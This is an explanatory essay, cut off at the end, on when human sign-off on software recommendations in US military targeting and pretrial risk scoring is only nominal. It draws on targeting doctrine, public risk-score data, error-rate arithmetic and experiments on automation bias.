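# Nominal human approval in AI-assisted targeting and sentencing

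## How strikes and court decisions come to a human for approval

Human approval is nominal when a person must sign off on what software proposes, but the outcome stays as proposed whether or not the proposal was right. This is a concern in warfare, where software helps armed forces find and rank targets, and in criminal courts, where it estimates how a defendant will behave. Commanders still have the formal power to approve strikes, and judges to release, detain or sentence defendants. How much that power affects the outcome depends partly on what reaches the commander or judge and on how much other people and programs have already decided.

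The American procedures are the easiest to follow in detail because US targeting doctrine is public and most of the research on risk scores in court is about the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed that research in *Man and Machine* and found it overwhelmingly American.

### From a nomination to a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a doctrine for targeting across the US armed forces, divides the work into six phases. A commander sets objectives and priorities. Staff develop targets and rank them, then work out which weapons suit each. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the damage. The phases overlap, and the cycle repeats.

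The second phase produces most of what the commander will later rely on. It begins with drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. When analysts identify a possible target, they nominate it for development and open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning details and legal information. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target moves to a list of candidates.

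Next, intelligence agencies may vet the target by examining whether it is what its nominators take it to be. The commander requests vetting when the risk of a mistake is high, or when civilians as well as the enemy may use the site. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take resources from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. In validation, a more formal check, a board compares the candidate target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list.

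Staff then select validated targets for a prioritised list, which the commander approves. They estimate the collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, and if the estimate passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Military lawyers advise along the way. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs rule out a decision made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Still, the commander approves the list at some distance from the evidence. Analysts have already judged whether a particular building is a command post, and staff have condensed the analysts' folder into a short brief.

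All of this takes more time than is available for some targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates deliberate targeting, which follows a plan, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets identified too late to be included in the plan. Dynamic targeting usually happens within the current 24-hour period. The law of war applies equally to both, but dynamic targeting leaves less time for checks.

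### Where software proposes and ranks

A decision support system is software that ranks, scores or recommends while a human keeps the authority to decide. In a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, list three things such software can do: filter and flag information, forecast events such as troop movements, and recommend actions. An autonomous weapon is different. Once someone has switched it on, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. (It need not contain any AI; some people count landmines.)

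An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack at once, whereas a decision support system's error causes harm only when a person acts on it. But decision support can be used in every phase of targeting, including the early ones when people draw up target lists, while autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can become unclear in practice. It would be much less clear if the person acted on everything the software produced.

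Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature that is openly critical of these systems, follows an invented strike. Software scanning satellite images flags unusual traffic at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and a program intercepts a text message from it and translates it from a dialect the analyst cannot read. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating, and command quickly approves sending a drone. The drone's software then labels crates and "military-aged males", and the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

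The story is fiction, so it cannot show how often this happens, although its scoring step resembles press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza as likely militants. It does show that whoever approves the strike also accepts the outputs of earlier steps, including a translation, an identity match and a score, which by then all look like facts in a file.

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main platform for this work. It grew out of a project that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven puts many intelligence feeds on one map; one command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video, and analysts review the labels. When a user picks a target, an algorithm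 proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. Language models answer questions and help develop courses of action. A Pentagon official said the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

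CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, and there is a decent argument for this. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, so software that gathers the data could leave more time for analysis. But the figures given concern output and staffing. In exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people matched one that had used more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSIS gives no rate of wrong detections, and it is unclear from the figures whether the time saved went into checking targets or into striking more of them.

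### From an arrest to a judge's decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. The defendant has not been convicted of the charge and may never be. The decision is largely a forecast of whether the defendant will return to court and whether the police will arrest them again in the meantime.

Many courts give the judge a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A common one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 past cases. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts use the tool. Pretrial officers complete it before the defendant's first appearance, according to DeMichele,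 Comfort and colleagues in *The Intuitive-Override Model*. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts the officers to official records, so nothing the defendant says in an interview counts.

The PSA is a simple points system based on nine factors, covering age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and missed court dates. It produces three results: a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the factors used for each result. The score for missing court uses four: a charge already pending at the time of the arrest, any earlier conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, and older missed hearings. Each carries a fixed number of points, and the total converts to the six-point scale. In its terms for courts,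 APPR (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, and requires the report to show all nine factors and the three results separately.

The PSA only produces scores. Each court system writes its own matrix, a grid that assigns recommended release conditions to each pair of scores. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reproduces the matrix from that county in New Mexico. For a defendant who scores 4 on both scales, the matrix recommends release with monitoring at level 3 out of 4. The study's sample had 1,079 such cases. The defendant missed court in 339 of them, and there was new criminal activity in 273.

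The cells for the highest scores used to read "Detain/Max Conditions". In 2023 the county changed the label to monitoring level 4, saying the tool was never meant to recommend detention. The supervision that went with those cells stayed the same, but a judge who glances at the report no longer sees the word "detain" beside a defendant's scores.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) prints the twelve questions and their points from Kentucky's earlier tool, in force from 2011 to 2013. A defendant would score 13, the top of the "moderate" band, with a settled address but no verified means of support (1 point), a new charge while another case is pending (7), an earlier missed hearing (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a felony conviction (1). If the new charge were one of the more serious felonies, one more point would make the defendant "high risk". Judges saw only the band. In June 2011 the state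 legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands and made no recommendation for the high band. From then on, although the forecast for each defendant had not changed, that single point decided whether the judge received a recommendation.

At the hearing, besides the score, the judge usually has the arresting officer's report, the facts of the case, the defendant's criminal history, and arguments from the prosecution and the defence, and often some account of the defendant's job, housing and family. DeMichele and colleagues note that judges make dozens of these decisions in a single session, so they have little time to consider any of this. The judge may then follow the recommendation or override it.

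### Why sentencing is a separate matter

Courts also use risk scores at sentencing, after a conviction. Some of these scores come from the LSI-R, a widely used instrument with roots in clinical psychology. Besides the score, a judge may weigh retribution (what the crime deserves) and deterrence.

Findings about bail are weak evidence about sentencing, for two reasons. First, overriding a risk score means something different in each setting. A judge who imprisons a low-scoring offender for a grave crime may fully accept that the person is unlikely to reoffend. A bail decision depends much more on the forecast, so a departure from the score looks more like disagreement with it. Second, the tools do not transfer well. APPR limits the PSA to people whose cases are still pending, and DeMichele and colleagues relay a warning that error rates can be large when a court uses a tool built for another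 phase.

### How often the scores are wrong

A forecasting tool makes a false positive error when it marks someone as a risk who would have done nothing, and a false negative error when it marks someone as safe who goes on to miss court or be arrested again. The expected number of each depends on the tool and on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is.

The PSA's violence flag is a good example. Severson and Ferguson followed 22,387 cases in which the defendant spent time in the community before the case ended. New violent criminal activity was rare: it occurred in 4.8 percent of cases overall and in 8.7 percent of those with the flag. Scaled down to 1,000 cases, their figures come to roughly this:

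| | New violent activity | None |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 15 | 154 |
| No flag | 33 | 798 |

The flag carries some information, since flagged defendants were about twice as likely as the rest to go on to new violent activity. But it was wrong about 154 of the 169 people it marked, and it missed 33 of the 48 who did go on to new violent activity. Much of the error among flagged defendants comes from the low base rate. If one defendant in five went on to new violent activity and the flag erred at the same rates, it would be right about roughly a third of the people it marked, instead of one in eleven. The same arithmetic would apply to a program that searches a city for combatants. The rarer combatants are among the people it scans, the larger the share of civilians among those it marks.

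Rare outcomes also make accuracy a poor measure. In the table the flag is right 813 times in 1,000, while a rule that flagged nobody would be right 952 times. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to fail had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with ties counting half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

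The figure in Bernalillo County was about 0.67 for missing court, 0.64 for new criminal activity and 0.57 for the violence flag. Those are ordinary results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The range for nine sentencing tools was 0.42 to 0.82, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. So the scores predict better than chance, usually by a moderate margin, but a judge who treated one as a settled fact about a defendant would often be wrong.

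These numbers cover only part of the population. A defendant who stays in jail cannot miss court or commit a new offence outside, so Severson and Ferguson had to drop 9,901 cases in which the defendant spent no time in the community, and nobody knows how the tool would have performed on them. The gap also affects judges because, as McKay points out, a mistaken detention does not come to light the way a mistaken release does.

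### The claim that a human decides

Officials and toolmakers in both fields give much the same answer to worries about such errors: the software advises and a human decides. The Arnold Foundation's handout *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* assures defendants that "the final decision will always be made by a judge". The U.S. Air Force treats targeting as a command function that requires the commander's oversight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the legal position in its *Frequently asked questions* that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, and it adds in a submission to the United Nations that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use a system.

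These statements about who holds authority are correct, but they would be just as correct of a judge who adopted every recommendation unread, or of a commander who signed each list as it arrived. Blanchard and Bruun worry that the human has become "a passive approver of system recommendations". One can't tell from the formal rule whether that has happened. One has to ask whether the person who signs has formed a view of the case, and whether that view would ever have changed the outcome of a bad proposal.

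## What makes an approval nominal

An approval was nominal if the outcome would have been the same had the recommendation been wrong in a way that it was the reviewer's job to catch. This is true even if the recommendation happened to be right and nobody came to harm. If the outcome would have changed, the approval was a real check, even if the reviewer only signed this time.

The words about the reviewer's job are needed because a forecast can be wrong without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a judge releases a low-scoring defendant, as the matrix recommends, and a month later the police arrest him for robbery. There may have been no sign of this at the hearing. But the judge could have noticed if the score was low because a clerk had overlooked a pending charge, or if the defendant had threatened a witness, which the PSA does not count. Likewise, nobody expects a commander to foresee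 that a family will drive past as the missile lands, but a commander should notice that the building in the file is a clinic.

An approval may also be a real check on some kinds of mistake and nominal for others. A commander who knows the city might spot a wrong address at once but have no way to spot a mistranslated phone message.

### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, asked what is at stake when a human only seems to control an automated decision. They count a human as "in the loop" if a machine does the initial sorting of cases and a person has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. Whether the person appears to have that influence is a separate matter, so there are four combinations:

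| | A human has influence | No human has influence |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to have it | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| No human appears to have it | Faux automation | Full automation |

An example of faux automation is a delivery robot that seems to drive itself while a worker in another country steers it. A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function but remains as ornament, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. A human presence can be ornamental in the same way, whether it is simulated by a chatbot or provided by a real person. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who insists on a paper insurance card and has no authority to make an exception. Nominal approval belongs in the same cell of the table as that clerk.

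The article's main objection is that the appearance of a human decision-maker misleads people who want to contest a decision. The customer pleads with the clerk, believing that a good argument might work. A defendant whose judge adopted every recommendation would be in the same position. People hit by a strike get no hearing, so this harm hardly arises for them. But the article describes a second harm that does apply to targeting: if citizens believe that humans are making the decisions, they can't properly debate whether to automate those decisions.

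A rule that someone must sign does not settle which cell a system belongs in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by their place in the chain of causes. A mandatory sign-off is a "gate" because no strike or order can go ahead without it, however routine the signature has become. Someone who watches an automated process and can stop it is at a "switch". The person at the gate is causally necessary but may do nothing to make the outcome right. The paper therefore argues that a well-prepared person at a switch can offer better protection than someone who clicks "approve" on every case.

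### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions a person must meet to reduce a system's risks. The person must be able to affect the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation and the options (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

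Approval of a strike or court decision is nominal unless the reviewer has the authority to refuse, information that does not come from the software, enough time, and competence, and faces no penalty for refusing.

A person can have authority on paper but not in practice. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes police searching air passengers whom software has picked out using booking records and social media data. In theory an officer may ignore the software. Wagner thinks this is very unlikely, partly because police forces also use the searches to test the software's predictions, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. A well-trained officer with plenty of time might see that a traveller is harmless and search anyway. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. Lack of choice may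 also affect how people see their own role. In the drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

Courts and armed forces differ most in how much independent information the person approving has. A bail hearing is designed to give the judge a second source, since the defence lawyer has good reason to dispute the prosecution's account. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention that a judge can consider expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, which a risk tool cannot. They also warn that judges respond to cues that carry little information, such as a defendant's demeanour, so having more information doesn't always help. A commander usually has only the staff's brief. If software supplied the material for that brief, a commander who reads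 it carefully still has nothing to compare it with.

Two sources are not independent if they tend to be wrong about the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes measuring this with a ratio that equals 1 when two checkers fail independently and rises above 1 when they tend to fail together. Suppose an analyst misses 50 percent of a varied set of planted mistakes but 80 percent of the mistakes the software makes, because both rely on the same translation program. The ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The relevant detection rate for judging the approval is the analyst's 20 percent on the software's own mistakes, not the 50 percent on planted ones.

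Wagner cites studies in which drivers taking over from a self-driving car needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A skilled driver with a working steering wheel and a clear view of the road will still hit something five seconds away. Whether the time available is enough depends on how long a competent person needs for the particular task.

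An analyst who has an intercepted message in the original and all afternoon to review it, but cannot read the dialect, lacks only competence. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it works through the other conditions, making a person more likely to know what is going on and to use the available powers well. It still belongs in a practical list as a separate item, because an organisation can supply the time and documents but assign someone without the skill to use them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests a demanding standard in which the reviewer can do the task unaided and shows it in periodic tests with planted errors.

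Penalties for refusing can be informal. An officer who wrongly rejects a target may have let an enemy fighter escape, and colleagues will hear about it. If the rejection was right, nothing happens, and the officer may have no evidence that it was right. Mistaken detentions rarely come to light, so a judge takes less risk in overriding a recommendation to release than a recommendation to detain. The same judge could therefore be a real check on recommendations to release but close to a nominal one on recommendations to detain.

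*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls the general problem "fictional human oversight" and observes that organisations can keep reviewers in place while losing the capacity to scrutinise what the machine recommends. An approval can still be nominal when all five requirements are met, because the reviewer may be exhausted or indifferent, or may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

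### Agreement and deference

A judge who agrees with a recommendation and one who defers to it can issue identical orders. Suppose two judges consider the same defendant and receive the same recommendation to release. One reads the police report, listens to both lawyers and concludes that release is right. She agrees with the recommendation, and would have ordered release without the score. The other defers to it, ordering release because the matrix recommends it.

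The way to distinguish a judge who agreed with the recommendation from one who deferred to it would be to change the recommendation and keep the defendant the same. If the matrix had recommended the strictest conditions for this defendant, the judge who agreed would have overridden it and the judge who deferred would have imposed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts 1999 research in which flight crews deferred in this way, following automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves.

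Deference often makes an approval nominal, but an approval can also be nominal without it. The clerk at the motor vehicle office might have thought hard about the rule on paper insurance cards and agree with it, but the approval is still nominal because the clerk could not have decided otherwise. A judge who habitually defers, on the other hand, might still stop at a report that lists someone else's convictions, so her approval is a real check on glaring mistakes, though on little else.

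Deferring can also be reasonable. If a tool forecasts better than a judge does, she will make fewer forecasting errors by following it than by relying on her own forecasts. But she then no longer protects anyone from the tool's errors.

Judges and tools can be expected to agree often even if judges never defer, because both work from much of the same material. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, the tool's forecast depends on recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's forecast depends on those facts, anything else the judge can observe, and noise. When the recorded facts point strongly one way, the judge and the tool will usually agree.

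The obvious way to tell agreement from deference is to have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the share of decisions with such a record as one of its indicators. This works less well for people who have used a system for years. Baum and Laux mention an analyst who has been exposed to a predictive model for so long that it has shaped their intuitions. Such an analyst may reach the model's conclusion before the model produces it, and neither they nor anyone else could easily tell whether that is agreement.

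### Ratification and delegation

To ratify a proposal is to approve it without judging its merits oneself. To delegate is to decide in advance what another person or a program may do without asking, and to answer for those limits. Suppose one commander authorises an air-defence system to fire at any incoming missile within a set area, without being consulted about each missile, while another signs a request for every strike without reading it. Neither has a view on any single engagement. But the first commander has judged whether the limits are narrow enough, and everyone involved knows that no human checks each shot. People who see the second commander's signature may think that the request was checked when it was not.

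Baum and Laux count setting such limits as a form of human control, provided that the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Green (2022), however, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reserves "human oversight" for judgement at the moment of a particular decision, which would exclude delegation.

Open delegation may be better than bad approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes that when the volume is high, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample of automated actions, kept within firm limits, than by approving every action one at a time, but it reports no experiment to test this. Its scheme permits delegation mainly where an action is easy to undo or someone can verify it independently, and asks for approval of each action where the consequences are grave and there is time for an informed review. A strike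 can't be undone, so if there is no time to review it properly and no independent way to verify the target, the scheme would allow neither delegation nor case-by-case approval. However, the paper deals with software security and notes that physical systems need separate treatment.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

Nobody can rerun a single case with a mistake added. Over many cases, though, one can ask how often a reviewer rejects recommendations that are wrong and how often the same reviewer rejects ones that are right. Call the share of wrong recommendations e. The reviewer rejects wrong ones at rate d, the detection rate, and right ones at rate f, the false rejection rate. Among the recommendations that the reviewer approves, the share that is wrong is then

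e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The error rate among approvals is the number of wrong recommendations the reviewer approves divided by the number of all recommendations the reviewer approves. Suppose a system is wrong 10 percent of the time, and its reviewer has a detection rate of 50 percent and a false rejection rate of 2 percent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 50 of them. The reviewer also rejects 18 of the 900 correct recommendations, for a total of 68 overrides, or 6.8 percent. Of the 932 recommendations the reviewer approves, 50 are wrong, so the error rate among approvals is about 5.4 percent.

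Now replace this person with one who rejects 6.8 percent of recommendations at random:

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 100) | Right ones rejected (of 900) | Approved | Error rate among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the errors | 50 | 18 | 932 | 5.4% |
| Rejects 6.8% at random | 7 | 61 | 932 | 10% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

The random reviewer has the same override rate as the discerning one but does not reduce the error rate, because the formula reduces to e whenever d and f are equal. Approvals contain fewer errors than the original recommendations only if d is greater than f, meaning that the reviewer is more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a correct one. The random reviewer does change some outcomes, but each of the 932 approvals would have been just as likely if the recommendation had been wrong.

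An override rate of 6.8 percent can result from either good or bad reviewing. If all 68 rejected recommendations were wrong, the error rate among approvals would be 3.4 percent. If all 68 were right, it would be 10.7 percent, which is higher than it would be with no reviewer.

Psychologists analyse such problems with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who look for errors in a system's output. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that in the standard version of the model, sensitivity is a distance measured in standard deviations, and zero means that the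 person cannot tell the two apart. The random reviewer scores zero and the discerning reviewer scores about 2.05.

If the discerning reviewer became more suspicious, with no gain in sensitivity, the detection rate could rise to 80 percent, but the false rejection rate would rise to about 11 percent. Errors among approvals would drop to 2.4 percent, but the reviewer would reject roughly 100 right recommendations instead of 18. That may be worthwhile for strikes, where approving a wrong target can kill people who should never have been in danger. It is harder to assess at bail, where wrongly rejecting a recommendation to release keeps someone in jail. Measures of overall performance can hide such shifts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two designs of decision support can appear equally accurate while leading their users to demand different amounts of evidence.

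An approval can be a real check and still do more harm than good. If the system were wrong only 1 percent of the time, the discerning reviewer would reject 5 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and about 20 right ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, want oversight to reduce the risks of human intervention as well as those of the AI.

### High agreement and short reviews

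Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" when the human is a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process, and gives seven criteria for recognising it, covering time, qualifications, liability, support, access to information, authority, and how far the person must adapt to the system. Two are popular in public debate. Wagner argues that a process is more likely to be quasi-automated the less time the reviewer has, and that a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency.

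Whether rare disagreement indicates nominal approval depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000, and the reviewer catches 9 of them and wrongly rejects one correct recommendation. The reviewer agrees with the system 99 percent of the time, yet reduces the error rate among approvals from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the system were wrong 10 percent of the time, the same 99 percent agreement would be damning, because the reviewer would override only 10 recommendations in 1,000 when 100 were wrong, and so could catch at most 10 percent of the errors. In general, the detection rate d can be no larger than the override rate divided by the system's error rate e.

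*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and holds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is right over many cases, but a short run may contain no errors to override. If a system is wrong 1 percent of the time, there is about a 60 percent chance that it makes no errors in 50 cases.

The speed of a review is just as ambiguous. Wagner quotes a figure from the EU's border agency that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That is long enough for a trained guard to compare a face with a passport photo, but not for anyone to read a target folder. A short review proves an approval nominal only if it left no time for a necessary check that nobody the reviewer could rely on had already made. Sterz and colleagues regard it as a real decision when a supervisor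 hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker. Long reviews prove little too, since a person can spend an hour on a file that contains no trace of the mistake.

Measuring d and f directly would give better evidence, but it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that many tasks have no stable standard for the correct outcome, which makes it hard to show that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer. One way around this is to plant recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. Another is to audit a sample of approvals, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests, instead of looking only at the overrides.

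### Hard cases

If a reviewer approves everything that a faultless machine proposes, the record is the same whether or not the reviewer studied each case. Under the counterfactual test, the approvals are real if the reviewer would have stopped a bad recommendation and nominal otherwise, even though the difference harms no one. Baum and Laux make a similar point that a monitor's vigilance matters even when there is no cause to step in, because the monitor would have stopped a defective output. The distinction matters even when an approval could not have improved anything, because a commander doesn't know that the machine is faultless and requires a signature in case it isn't.

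When a reviewer reads only the machine's own summary, their approval is nominal for any mistake that can't be detected from that text. A careful reviewer can catch contradictions, such as a man's age given as 30 in one place and 60 in another. But if the software matched a phone to the wrong man and then described that man accurately, the summary will be consistent but false, and the reviewer won't be able to find the error however carefully they read.

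The opposite case is an officer who has studied a site for weeks and approves a strike on it in ten seconds. The quick approval is a real check on the site's identity and layout, because this officer would know at once if the file named the wrong building. It is not a check on later changes, such as a family that moved in yesterday, unless the officer looks at recent evidence. If the officer spent those weeks reading reports from the same software, the officer is in the same position as the careful reader of summaries, despite having read more.

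Finally, a reviewer may be free to refuse but have to write a report after doing so. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and refusal here is a real option. They also note that accountability can work both ways. People who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but a reviewer who has doubts and no good explanation for them may approve to avoid the report. Suppose the second effect is stronger, and the duty to report halves both the detection rate and the false rejection rate of the discerning reviewer, to 25 and 1 percent. Errors among approvals rise from 5.4 to 7.8 percent. The approval is still not nominal, since the reviewer stops 25 of every 100 wrong recommendations, but it has lost about half its value as a check. If approvals also required a report, refusing would no longer be the only choice that meant extra work.

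## Experiments on how people respond to a machine's recommendation

In an experiment, the researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how often people follow them. For years most of these experiments were about aviation, but some now deal with military targeting and with risk scores in court. In simulated drone strikes, people gave up their own judgement in most cases where a robot disagreed with them, but in a study of court predictions, participants changed only 7 percent of their answers. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted, and part probably comes from whether participants could check the answer themselves.

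### Why a reviewer might follow or reject software

Suppose software labels a building as a weapons store, but a recent photo in the file shows children's clothes drying on the roof. A reviewer with automation bias sees the clothes and approves the strike anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls this an error of commission, in which someone acts on bad guidance. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no warning, for instance when it has not flagged a clinic next door.

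Complacency is a failure to look. After two hundred files without a problem, for example, a reviewer stops opening the photo. Many definitions of automation bias include this failure, but complacency in particular should make reviewing worse as the software gets better. There is some support for this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

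Anchoring pulls a person's estimate towards a number they have seen. For example, a judge who would have put a defendant's risk at 20 percent might settle on 35 after seeing a score that implies 60. She has thought about the case and may sincerely regard the estimate as her own. The shift changes her order only if it moves her estimate past the level at which she would detain the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring in professional judges, and evidence of it in court records. The judges worked without software, so this research makes anchoring on a risk score plausible but doesn't measure it.

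Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is people's tendency to reject software in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the software is more reliable. Aversion raises both the detection rate and the false rejection rate, while automation bias lowers both. An averse reviewer can therefore look independent while wrongly rejecting more recommendations.

### Redirecting a missile

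An early military experiment came out of the US Navy's plans for a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. If a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert, perhaps from as many as 128. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked whether software should recommend a missile or only list those that could reach the target.

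The participants were 64 undergraduates who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz, which six others failed. Each worked through two scenarios on paper, using a grid of missiles and targets that showed how much time remained for each choice. In one scenario, the grid also showed the software's ranking, with a black circle for the best match and a white circle for a poor one. Half of the participants also received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

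People decided faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. The ranking made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but people who had it made more mistakes when its top choice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024; chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty).

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because participants given a wrong recommendation also had to account for an extra piece of intelligence, which may have made their problem harder. A fairer test compares people who face the same problem with and without advice. Cummings and Guerlain cite such a study, by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), of how pilots respond to ice on the aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

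Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype would show every missile that could reach the target and recommend none. They were wary of designs in which the computer picks a missile and carries out its choice once the operator approves. The operator then skips earlier steps, such as comparing the missiles and considering what each choice would leave uncovered, and has to approve the computer's choice without what those steps would have taught them.

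### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people take part in a simulated drone campaign after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right.

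| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have lost no accuracy by ignoring the robot, but if they had always given way to it, they would have been right in only about 28 percent of the laboratory trials where it disagreed with them. Their actual behavior fell between these extremes. They were more likely to give way when their first answer had been wrong, and less likely when they had first identified civilians.

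Those are high rates for random advice, but participants couldn't know that it was random. Those who changed their answers had been unsure of their first ones, rating their confidence at about 50 out of 100. In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Switching was sensible given that belief, but the belief was unfounded because they had seen no evidence of the robot's skill. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed text, and in 67.9 percent with a talking humanoid.

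The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could not recheck it, however careful they were. The experiment is therefore most informative about reviewers who can no longer consult the evidence, such as a commander whose brief omits it. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

### Friend or enemy, in nine countries and at West Point

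In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task in which participants could usually check the advice they were given. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, that was labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

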